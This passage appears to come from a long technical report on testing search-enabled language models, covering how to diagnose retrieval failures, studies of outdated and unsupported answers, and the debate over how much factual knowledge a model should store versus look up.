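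The best choice of test depends on where the agent will work. An agent that answers general questions from the public web can also use its memory, so a BrowseComp score is a reasonable guide if the questions haven't leaked. For questions about last week's news or a company's private files, the model will rarely start with a good guess. A test built from recent facts is closer to that situation, and one built from the company's own files would be closer still.

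## Finding where answers with search go wrong

A search agent can give a wrong answer for several reasons that need different remedies. A better search engine helps when the right page never appears in the agent's search results, but it does little when the page appears and the agent doesn't open it. To tell such cases apart, a tester needs the correct answer, a page that supports it, and the agent's transcript, which records its queries, the results it received, the pages it opened and its final answer.

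The tester first checks that the official answer is right, then works down this table and stops at the first row that fits:

| Error | Sign in the transcript | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Page not found | No search result leads to a page with the right answer | Run the question again with a different retriever |
| Page found but not opened | A page with the right answer is among the results, but the agent never opened it | Put the page in the prompt |
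| Page opened but not believed | The agent opened the right page, found nothing that contradicted it, and still answered differently | Ask the question closed-book and see whether the model gives the same wrong answer |
| Sources conflict | The agent read pages with different answers and chose the wrong one | Remove the misleading pages and run the question again |
| Answer goes beyond its sources | The answer includes a claim that the cited page doesn't support | Compare each claim with the page it cites |

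A long answer can contain many claims and go wrong in several ways, so the tester should apply the table to each claim separately.

### The page was not found

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on the day's news for two weeks in February 2026. Each day, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote multiple-choice questions from new BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and the chatbots answered them with their own web search switched on. The chatbots averaged 88.1% across 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash itself scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-4o mini lowest, at 69.0%.

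Suzgun and colleagues then had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough to answer the question. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the split between the two largest groups is rough.

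Some of the answers in the second group were wrong only by the BBC's figures. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%, while English-language shipping sites gave 10–12% for a different period and scope. A chatbot that answered from those sites was marked wrong, although a user might have been satisfied with either figure. Before blaming the search engine, a tester should check that the question is specific enough to rule out the other answer.

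Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the problem was probably search. Turning search on added 31 points to GPT-5's accuracy in English but only 15 in Hindi. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site. However, Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots answered less accurately in every language.

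A page can also be inaccessible because its publisher blocks AI companies' crawlers, as the BBC tries to do. This didn't matter much here. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90.4% without ever citing the BBC, so other sites usually had the same facts.

### The page was found but not opened

In a test dated August 8, 2026, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It wrongly answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

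The example comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which collects 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, including footballers' clubs, companies' quarterly revenues and warnings on drug labels. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the tester can recognize an answer that is wrong because it is old.

Walters and colleagues first tested Luna with OpenAI's own search. They then gave Luna and five open-weight models a fixed set of ten results for each fact, one of which always led to a page with the current value. A model could open pages or answer from the titles and snippets alone. In one of the tasks, it had to judge a claim that contained either the current or the outdated value. The table gives the share of verdicts that were correct, leaving out cases where the model said it couldn't verify the claim. The last column covers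 all the tasks:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Gain in points | Searches in which it opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's search | 55.7% | 97.5% | 41.9 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed results | 54.6% | 89.6% | 35.0 | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 40.2 | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.0% | 93.1% | 42.1 | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.1% | 92.4% | 40.3 | 7.9% |
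| Gemma 4 31B | 45.7% | 77.2% | 31.5 | 64.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 30.0 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 85.4% | 27.0 | 76.0% |

Without search, the models did about as well as a coin toss, as expected for changes that happened after their training. The fixed search results raised their accuracy by 27.0 to 42.1 points. These gains understate the benefit, because the models also answered more often with search. GLM-5.3-Flash gave a verdict on 194 claims without search and on 385 with it. When Luna had to supply the value itself, which is much harder to guess, its accuracy rose from 23.3% without search to 93.5% with OpenAI's search.

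The models that usually opened no pages gained the least. But Luna opened no pages in more than half of its searches with OpenAI's tool and still had the best score in the table. OpenAI's search returned 23 results on average instead of ten, which may have made the snippets more useful.

Across all the runs with fixed results, 6.4% of answers from snippets alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Part of this gap comes from differences between the models, since Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate on open questions. The gap was widest in sport. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of sports answers from snippets were outdated, compared with 2.1% when the model cited a page it had opened. The snippets included the player's old club for about 70% of the sports facts and the new club for about 70%, so a model that didn't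 open a page often had to choose between the two.

Walters and colleagues tested the effect of not reading more directly, with 50 claims that a footballer or basketball player was still at his former club. The numbers show how often each model wrongly accepted the claim:

| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
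| Player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures, and it made no mistakes when the page was in its context. This is good evidence that not opening the page caused the errors. Qwen's results are harder to interpret. It accepted only one false claim when it had no evidence, but every claim in this test was false, so a model that tended to reject claims would do well even without the relevant knowledge. Search seems to have led Qwen to accept some of the false claims.

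Readers would catch many of these errors by opening a citation. When the models gave outdated answers to open questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers.

Outdated answers may be more common in ordinary conversation than in this test. Most of the prompts required the answer to end with a verdict from a fixed set, which included "cannot verify". In a separate check without search, adding this requirement lowered Luna's rate of accepting false claims by 17.5 points.

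### The page was opened but not believed

Walters and colleagues found that models that had opened at least one page gave an outdated answer in only 25 of 1,622 cases (1.5%). In some of those 25, the model may have opened the wrong page. But Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even with the correct page in its prompt.

To see what happens inside a model in such cases, Walters and colleagues gave three open-weight models a short list of facts about a player, including his old club, and asked for his current one. A second version of the prompt added his Wikipedia page, which named the new club. Language models process input in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which words a model would favour if it answered at a given layer. In Qwen's failures, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the end. GPT-OSS-20B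 showed the same pattern, while in Gemma the old club stayed ahead. The page had therefore influenced all three models, but too weakly to change the answer.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the prompt named the old club, so the page had to outweigh both the prompt and what the model remembered. Walters and colleagues also didn't intervene in the layers to test whether the late reversal caused the wrong answer.

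In another task, the models had to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Walters and colleagues corrected 41 of 157 failures by repeating the whole prompt after each page the model opened. This may have helped because the question otherwise sits several long pages back in the input.

In the news study, 8.2% of errors occurred because chatbots favored their own reasoning or prior beliefs over the evidence they had found. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet it had the third-best overall score, so favoring its own reasoning may also have helped it avoid some bad sources. Agents in the LiveBrowseComp study often left supporting documents unused, possibly for the same reason.

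### The sources conflict, or none of them helps

Sometimes the agent is right to distrust a page. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a Google search returns either a mixture of right and wrong answers or no right answer. A core set of 111, called Seal-0, contains only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three other models failed in each of 10 to 15 attempts. Those five models score zero on Seal-0 because of how Pham and colleagues chose the questions.

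| Model | All 254 questions, without search | All 254 questions, with search | Seal-0, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9% | 60.2% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

Search cut DeepSeek-R1's score in half. Even if search recovered none of the questions the model had missed, the share of its correct answers that it lost, h, was at least 51%. Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into R1's prompt rather than having it search, and it answered from them even when it could have answered correctly without them. Its accuracy fell by 20.8 points on questions about events before 2024 and rose by 5.4 points on questions about 2025. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI had trained to use search, scored much higher with it.

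GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in the paper, so these scores don't show how well late-2026 models handle conflicting sources. Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, so some of them may have been in its training data or search results.

Pham and colleagues report that unhelpful search results hurt accuracy more than conflicting ones. With search, o3 correctly answered 30.0% of the questions with unhelpful results and 34.7% of those with conflicting results. These percentages imply 110 questions with unhelpful results and 144 with conflicting ones, too few for a five-point gap to mean much. Most of the models also tested without search did slightly worse on the unhelpful-results questions even then.

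More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7% at its lowest reasoning setting, 17.1% at the middle one and 14.4% at the highest. The smaller o4-mini fell from 6.3% to 5.4% to 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suspect that long reasoning over poor search results makes answers worse, but o4-mini's decline is two questions out of 111.

Better search alone wouldn't solve SealQA's questions. When Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only a document that contained or implied the right answer, it got 48.0% of 254 questions right. The same model scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when given the supporting documents. Many SealQA questions require counting, reading a chart or telling similar events apart. The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers with 15 minutes per question and free use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50. They averaged 50.4% when given five links,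 one of which had the right answer.

A question can also conflict with the sources. Suzgun and colleagues had a language model alter one detail in questions about real news events. One altered question asked who made up a group of six avalanche survivors, but the BBC article had described the nine people who died. The options included the article's description of the dead, and the correct choice was "insufficient information to answer".

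Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. On the altered ones, Grok scored 70%, Gemini 55%, Claude 46% and GPT-5 only 19%. Claude flagged the false premise 78% of the time but often still chose a wrong option. Those errors are less harmful than they look, because someone who read the whole reply would see the warning. GPT-5 flagged only 36% of the false premises.

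Some of the marking was strict. One altered question credited the 53% figure to the wrong organization, and a chatbot that answered "53%" was marked wrong, although the figure was in the article. Each model answered only 100 of these questions, all in English. The results are strong evidence that the models differ, but they don't measure how often real users' mistaken questions lead to wrong answers.

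### The answer goes beyond its sources

A model can cite a suitable page and still make a claim that the page doesn't support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but wrote that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, an automated judge picks out individual claims, fetches the cited pages, including PDFs, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. For programming, it checks the whole response for software packages or functions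 that don't exist. Fan and colleagues count a failure of any of these checks as a hallucination. This definition is broader than the one used for AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, because it includes true claims with the wrong citation.

The table gives the share of claims, or of responses for programming, that failed. GPT-5.2 used written reasoning in both conditions:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, without search | GPT-5.2, with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
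|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, by 15.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 29.8 for Opus 4.5. Each model's rate rose with search in one subject, but only by two or three points. These increases could be due to chance, since the samples were small: at most 1,500 claims from 100 legal conversations and 600 programming responses.

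Search removed most of the invented and mistaken references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Opus 4.5's fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's went beyond what the cited source supported. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they described details of papers they hadn't read in full. Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopedias more often and research papers less often than GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the gap between them.

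The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge is accurate enough to show that search left many unsupported claims, but small differences between models could come from its errors.

Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next, because the model's input includes its earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation. A tester can catch this in a transcript by tracing a bad citation back to where it first appeared.

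### What a score above 90% predicts

GPT-5 with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, according to Fan and colleagues. It scored 85.0% on the multiple-choice news questions, 63.8% on SealQA and 19% on the questions with false premises. The testers used different versions and settings, but the drop is far too large for that to be the main cause. A SimpleQA score above 90% predicts performance well on similar questions, which have a correct premise and one short, stable, published answer. It is little help in predicting how a model will handle a false premise or sources that disagree.

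A test's format also affects how well its score predicts performance in ordinary use, since people rarely offer a chatbot five possible answers. Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's news questions with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% without them. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, so a multiple-choice score is more useful for choosing between chatbots than for predicting how often one will be right.

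OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates in real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 with reasoning got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and the older o3 got 12.7% wrong. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses and 22.0% of o3's. These rates are much lower than HalluHard's, partly because HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions and counts unsupported claims as well as false ones.

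Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a long answer. GPT-5's responses contained about 7.2 correct claims each, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect, so it made roughly one error for every three responses. Most of these errors were minor.

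## Deciding whether stored knowledge limits a task

A low closed-book score matters only if the task needs information the model can neither recall nor easily look up. Search can supply most short published facts, so a developer might leave them out of the model and use its parameters for reasoning instead. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge developers can leave out.

### The case for a small reasoning model

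Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks language models store too much knowledge. In a June 2025 post, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

He gave his reasons that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the model with facts, and it teaches the model general methods, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. He wants to keep the methods and remove much of the factual knowledge: "You don't need or want the knowledge." He suspects that stored facts do some harm, because a model that remembers the usual answer relies on it even in unusual situations. People are bad at memorizing, and he thinks this forces them to look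 for general patterns.

Karpathy's example was nanochat, the code behind the small models that Gu and colleagues tested. Programs that train a model on eight processors normally use a standard component to combine the results. Karpathy had written his own, and coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard one. This is one anecdote about an unusual program and the assistants of 2025. But Qwen3-8B made a similar mistake in Walters and colleagues' test: it accepted a footballer's old club as correct even though the prompt included his current Wikipedia page.

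Andrej Karpathy predicted that a very good cognitive core might need only a billion parameters. In 20 years, he said, such a model could hold a productive conversation, recognize when it didn't know a fact, and look it up. He thinks today's models are large mainly because the web is full of junk, and most of their capacity goes into memorizing it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give this some support, since junk text reduced capacity for useful facts by as much as twentyfold.

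There is good evidence that one kind of reasoning fits into a small model. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and science problems. It scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 78.3%, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, scored 81.8%. The paper's explanation, like Li's, is that reasoning methods compress well but facts don't.

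The same small model trailed larger ones on GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires more factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues don't claim that their model can replace a large general one. Their model also learned from solutions written by stronger models, so a small reasoning model may still need a large model with broad knowledge to help train it. Karpathy expects his cognitive core to need one too.

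Storing rare facts also takes a lot of training for information that few people ask about. Li gives the example of a museum's founding year, which could fall anywhere between 1500 and 2025. Those 500 or so possibilities amount to nine bits of information, which would take up only four or five parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per parameter. But their models stored facts that efficiently only after seeing each one about 1,000 times.

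### The case for remembering more

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats search as a way of covering up a weakness. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. It received nine of the ten points for general knowledge, four of the ten for retrieving what it had stored, and none for storing new memories. Its retrieval score included none of the four points available for avoiding hallucinations.

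They argue that search hides two problems. A model can't reliably recall what is in its weights and, more seriously in their view, it has no lasting memory that it can update with private conversations and changing circumstances. A database of documents can hold some of this material, but they think it can't replace the kind of memory a person uses to learn from experience.

These objections matter more for a definition of AGI than for choosing a tool. Someone who wants a museum's founding year doesn't care whether search is compensating for a bad memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. The lack of lasting memory does affect users, who may have to explain the same thing to an assistant every day, but closed-book benchmarks don't measure this.

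The AI safety researcher Maksym Andriushchenko objects that, in practice, agents can't search for every statement. An agent that works for hours relies on many facts, most of which it never writes down.

The Alice AI team at Yandex, a Russian technology company, makes a similar case from experience with its own assistant in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The team argues that search works well for a single missing fact, but that harder requests often require several facts. Each round of searching adds delay and may bring in irrelevant text, which makes it harder to write a coherent answer. The team wants its model to know a broad range of facts and to search for rare or recent ones.

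Karpathy partly agrees. When Patel pressed him on how small a model could get, he said it should keep some basic knowledge and not look up everything, "because then you can't think in your head". He would leave out only esoteric facts. So both sides want a model that knows common things and looks up rare ones. They disagree about how much counts as common and whether extra knowledge is useful or distracting.

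### How memory helps a model search

A model needs some stored knowledge to write a good query. Suppose a user describes a hot, swollen big toe that started hurting overnight. With stored knowledge of gout, the model can search for its treatment and for other conditions that look like it. Otherwise, it can only search for the symptoms, and the results depend on whether a good page uses the same words.

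Knowledge also helps a model recognize the right page. There are two famous musicians called John Williams, an American film composer and an Australian guitarist. A model that has stored this fact can reject a page about the wrong one. Otherwise, it might combine their careers.

A model also has to ignore pages that don't help, even if they are on the right subject. The Alice AI team tested this by asking factual questions with and without related documents that didn't contain the answer. Adding the documents lowered the model's scores by 30% to 40%, even though it could still answer from memory. These are relative falls, so a score of 60% would have dropped to between 36% and 42%.

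The team traced the problem to its own training data. The documents in its artificial long-document examples always contained the answer, so the model had learned to rely on them too heavily. Adding examples with irrelevant documents reduced the relative fall to 10%, which would take a score of 60% down to 54%. The finished model had not simply learned to ignore documents, since it still tied for the best score among six models on a test of finding and using figures in long financial reports. Karpathy's coding assistants had the opposite fault, since they relied more on their memory than on the code they were given.

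Some tasks don't state the question that a search would answer. In one task from HardMultiQA, a Russian-language benchmark from the same team, the model has to correct any errors in a short description of urbech, a nut paste. The description wrongly lists shells as an ingredient, along with seeds, kernels and the oil released in processing. A model with rough stored knowledge of how people make nut paste will catch the error immediately. A model without it has no reason to check "shells" before any other word, and it can't check every word in a long document. The assistant that has to recall that lilies are poisonous to cats faces the same problem.

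Memory is most useful when a task combines many facts. To answer another HardMultiQA question, a model has to rank four rodents by size (the capybara, the guinea pig, the mara and the rock cavy). Four sizes are easy to look up, but a doctor considering 20 diseases, each with ten typical signs, would need 200 searches to check every sign separately. A doctor who knows the diseases can quickly rule out most of them and look up only the doubtful cases.

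An agent can run independent searches at the same time, so searching causes the most delay when each search depends on the previous result. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of AI assistants, describes knowledge stored in a model's weights as fast to use and easy to combine in new ways, but imperfect and hard to correct. For the doctor's task, a model could use its memory to choose a shortlist and then search to confirm the details that affect treatment.

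### Knowledge that no page states

Some useful knowledge isn't written down anywhere. Anyone can download the finished nanochat code, which is about 8,000 lines long. Karpathy told Patel that he built it up in pieces rather than writing it from top to bottom. Someone who studied only the finished code wouldn't know where to start, and a search engine can't return the order he followed unless he publishes it.

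Other knowledge is spread so thinly over many pages that no single page states it. An experienced editor can tell that a paragraph sounds like a press release, and a builder can tell that a quote for a new roof is suspiciously low. A model may learn such things from thousands of examples during pretraining, while a search returns only a few pages at a time. Such knowledge also makes it harder to separate facts from methods in the way Karpathy proposes, because a sense of what a roof should cost involves both. Closed-book benchmarks mostly don't test this kind of knowledge, because their questions need verifiable answers.

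People who haven't studied a subject may not be able to use facts about it, even when those facts are on the web. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs answered 65% of GPQA questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields reached only 34% despite having web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%.

The gap is partly by design, because GPQA (the "GP" stands for "Google-proof") was meant to contain questions that a web search wouldn't solve. The experts had also learned from years of study how to reason about chemistry or physics, so they differed from the others in more than the facts they remembered. GPQA's baseline is therefore good evidence that access to information isn't the same as understanding it, but it can't show how much of an expert's advantage comes from memory. Current models have also been trained on a far wider range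 of text than any of the people who took the test have read.

### Why a model doesn't know something

If missing knowledge does limit a task, search can help, as can a larger model. The Alice AI team found that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger model without it. This result supports Karpathy's side of the argument. But the comparison didn't include a larger model with search, which might have done better still, and search helps most on short questions.

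The team then investigated why its models lacked facts that were on the web. It found pages that helped answer the benchmark questions, confirmed in training experiments that adding them raised scores, and checked whether they were already in its training data. The final corpus contained 35% of the pages. Yandex had collected another 24% but filtered them out, and it had never collected the remaining 41%. A model may have seen some of the same facts on other pages, but much of the missing knowledge was probably due to gaps in the training data, not a lack of parameters.

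Yandex responded by doubling the raw text it collected and improving its filters. In a comparison of models trained from scratch on two trillion tokens each, the new data mixture raised the HardMultiQA score from 51.2% to 56.1%. Changes to the model's architecture and training settings added about two points each.

Longer training runs on a much larger corpus didn't produce the expected gains in factual knowledge, and some scores fell. The Yandex team attributes this to each useful fact becoming a smaller share of the text, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget facts that appear too rarely in training. Yandex then had a model rewrite about 30% of its factual web pages in different styles and turn them into questions and answers, so that each fact appeared more often and in more forms. This contributed to a gain of about five points on HardMultiQA.

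The finished model, with 80 billion parameters, scored 67.9% on that test, while a DeepSeek model with 284 billion scored 65.4%. On TriviaQA, which is in English, it scored 79.0% and the DeepSeek model scored 89.4%. Yandex had chosen much of its model's data for Russian-speaking users, and the model's knowledge reflects that. Parameter count is a poor predictor of how well a model answers questions on a particular subject, especially when its developer trained it for a particular country or profession.

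A model may also have stored a fact without producing it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models with and without written reasoning over many attempts at each question. The models with reasoning solved more questions, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that reasoning brought up facts that repeated guessing didn't. Weaker models gained the most. Ma and Hewitt found that asking a model to think step by step helped even when it was already reasoning, but the average gain was only 0.8 points across four models and two sets of questions. Letting a model reason before concluding that it doesn't know something is worthwhile because it is cheaper than training a larger model.

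### When a model should search

A model with a search tool still has to decide whether to use it. An early study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), showed that searching every time could be a mistake. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia views. The study tested GPT-3 from memory and then with one Wikipedia paragraph chosen by a retriever.

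GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the retrieved paragraph, and 49% incorrectly both times. Adding the paragraph changed 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Closed-book accuracy, C, was therefore 34%, and accuracy with retrieval was 41%. The recovered share, g, was 17/66, or 26%, and the lost share, h, was 10/34, or 29%.

Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat GPT-3 without one. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better from memory. Most of the errors that retrieval introduced came from the retriever, whose paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of those questions, compared with 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected.

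Searching raises the score when (1 − C)g − Ch is positive, or equivalently when C is below g/(g + h). With GPT-3's figures, that threshold is 47%. If g and h were the same for every type of question, retrieval would have lowered GPT-3's score on any type that the model answered correctly more than 47% of the time without it.

Modern search tools raise this threshold a lot. In Braintrust's test, GLM-5.2 used search to answer about 79% of the questions it had missed without it. If a model with the same g lost 5% of its right answers by searching, search would still improve its accuracy until it knew 94% of the answers. The PopQA warning about common facts therefore mostly no longer applies to an agent that can search the web again when the first page doesn't help. It still applies to a system that has to answer after receiving one passage from a poor retriever.

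Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieving only when it was likely to help. They set a popularity threshold for each type of question, such as who directed a film, and retrieved passages only for subjects below it. The best version combined retrieved passages with passages that GPT-3 wrote from memory. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. In some tests, selective retrieval also halved the cost of running GPT-3. But popularity is a crude guide, because many facts about famous people are obscure.

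In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide for themselves whether to search. In the first stage, a model practises answering the same questions from memory and with search, and receives a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then have it answer each training question several times from memory, and label the question as not needing a search if at least half of the answers are right. In the second stage, the model learns to reason about whether it knows enough and to predict that label. Given a new question, it first decides whether to answer from memory or with search, then answers that way.

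To measure the decisions, Lin and colleagues used an F1 score for spotting questions that the model could answer from memory. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the questions it chose to answer from memory it got right, and how many of the questions it could have answered from memory it recognized. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions, using Wikipedia as the datastore. "Search-R1" is an existing training method that rewards only correct answers, and the third row subtracts a little from the reward for every search:

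| Training method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen decision F1 | Llama accuracy | Llama decision F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 23.1% | 23.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Penalty for each search | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.2% | 53.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 39.0% | 60.6% |

Search-R1 had the highest accuracy because it searched for nearly everything. AdaSearch reduced unnecessary searches by 34% to 38% but lowered accuracy by about two points. The simple penalty lowered accuracy by about four or five points because it also taught the models to skip searches they needed.

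AdaSearch's decisions were still poor. When the models chose to rely on memory, Qwen answered correctly only 45% of the time and Llama 53%. Accuracy fell so little partly because these small models often fail with search too. Lin and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and one that knows more, or judges its own knowledge more accurately, might do much better.

Whether to give up two points of accuracy for a third fewer searches depends on the task. A person with one medical question should prefer the extra search, but a company that answers millions of simple questions a day might not. Fewer searches also mean fewer chances to read a malicious page or reveal private information in a query. A model that always searches gets a decision F1 of zero, even if every answer is correct, so the score reflects how sparingly a model searches as much as how well it judges when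 to search.

### From the task to the bottleneck

A tester can check directly whether missing knowledge limits an agent's performance. An expert writes a page of background on the subject that covers the main terms and ideas but not the answer, and the agent repeats the task with the same search tool. If the score rises clearly, the agent probably lacked knowledge that it did not search for. If the score rises only when the tester provides the source documents, the problem is more likely to be search. If neither helps, the agent may be reasoning badly, or the task may depend on something nobody has written down. The background page must not contain hints about the solution, which is hard to ensure.

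Without such a test, the features of the task give a reasonable first guess. Many tasks have more than one of them:

| Feature of the task | Example | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| One published fact, with time to search | Finding the year a small museum opened | Search, including whether the agent opens the right page |
| One fact that changes | Naming a company's current chief executive | Up-to-date search results |
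| Many separate facts | Listing the opening years of 300 museums | The cost and number of searches |
| Many facts that affect one another | Working out which of 20 diseases fits a patient's symptoms | Stored knowledge, which narrows down what to look up |
| A mistake that nobody has pointed out | Noticing a wrong ingredient in a long cookbook | Stored knowledge |
| Specialist understanding | Solving a graduate-level chemistry problem | Stored knowledge and reasoning |
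| Knowledge that nobody has written down | Deciding which part of a large program to build first | Practice, or help from someone who has done it |
| An answer needed within a second or two | Replying to a caller during a phone conversation | Stored knowledge |
| A tiny budget for each item | Sorting ten million customer messages by subject | Stored knowledge |
| Private documents | Checking whether a company's lease allows subletting | Access to the files, and a retriever that finds the right clause |
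| No internet connection | Identifying a plant on a remote mountain | Stored knowledge, or a reference book saved on the device |

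## Estimating how much pretraining retrieval can replace

A developer who wants a model to answer more factual questions can train a larger model on more text or give the existing model a datastore to search. To compare these options, researchers measure a model's score with retrieval, estimate how much training compute a model without retrieval would need to reach the same score, and divide that estimate by the compute used to train the first model. If a model with a datastore matches one trained with five times the compute, the datastore is a fivefold compute multiplier. Some studies use parameters or training tokens instead of compute.

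Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

### Early estimates

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind model that retrieved text as it made predictions. RETRO split each document into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, a retriever found similar passages in a database, and RETRO used those passages and the text that had followed them to predict the next chunk. With a database of two trillion tokens, it predicted varied English text about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many parameters. For models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, adding retrieval improved prediction about as much as making the model ten times larger.

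That tenfold rate is for predicting text, where a retriever can help by finding a near copy of the passage. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, and concluded that RETRO gained both from copying and from more general use of what it retrieved. In later work, stricter removal of overlapping text greatly reduced the prediction gain but hardly changed accuracy on Natural Questions, so we can infer little about question answering from the tenfold rate.

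The later work was Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. They built a public datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens and put the top three passages into the prompts of ordinary models. These are their results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. As before, the last column assumes that retrieval spoiled no right answers:

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Lowest possible g |
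|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 77.0% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 11% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 49.3% | 6% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 39.4% | 4% |

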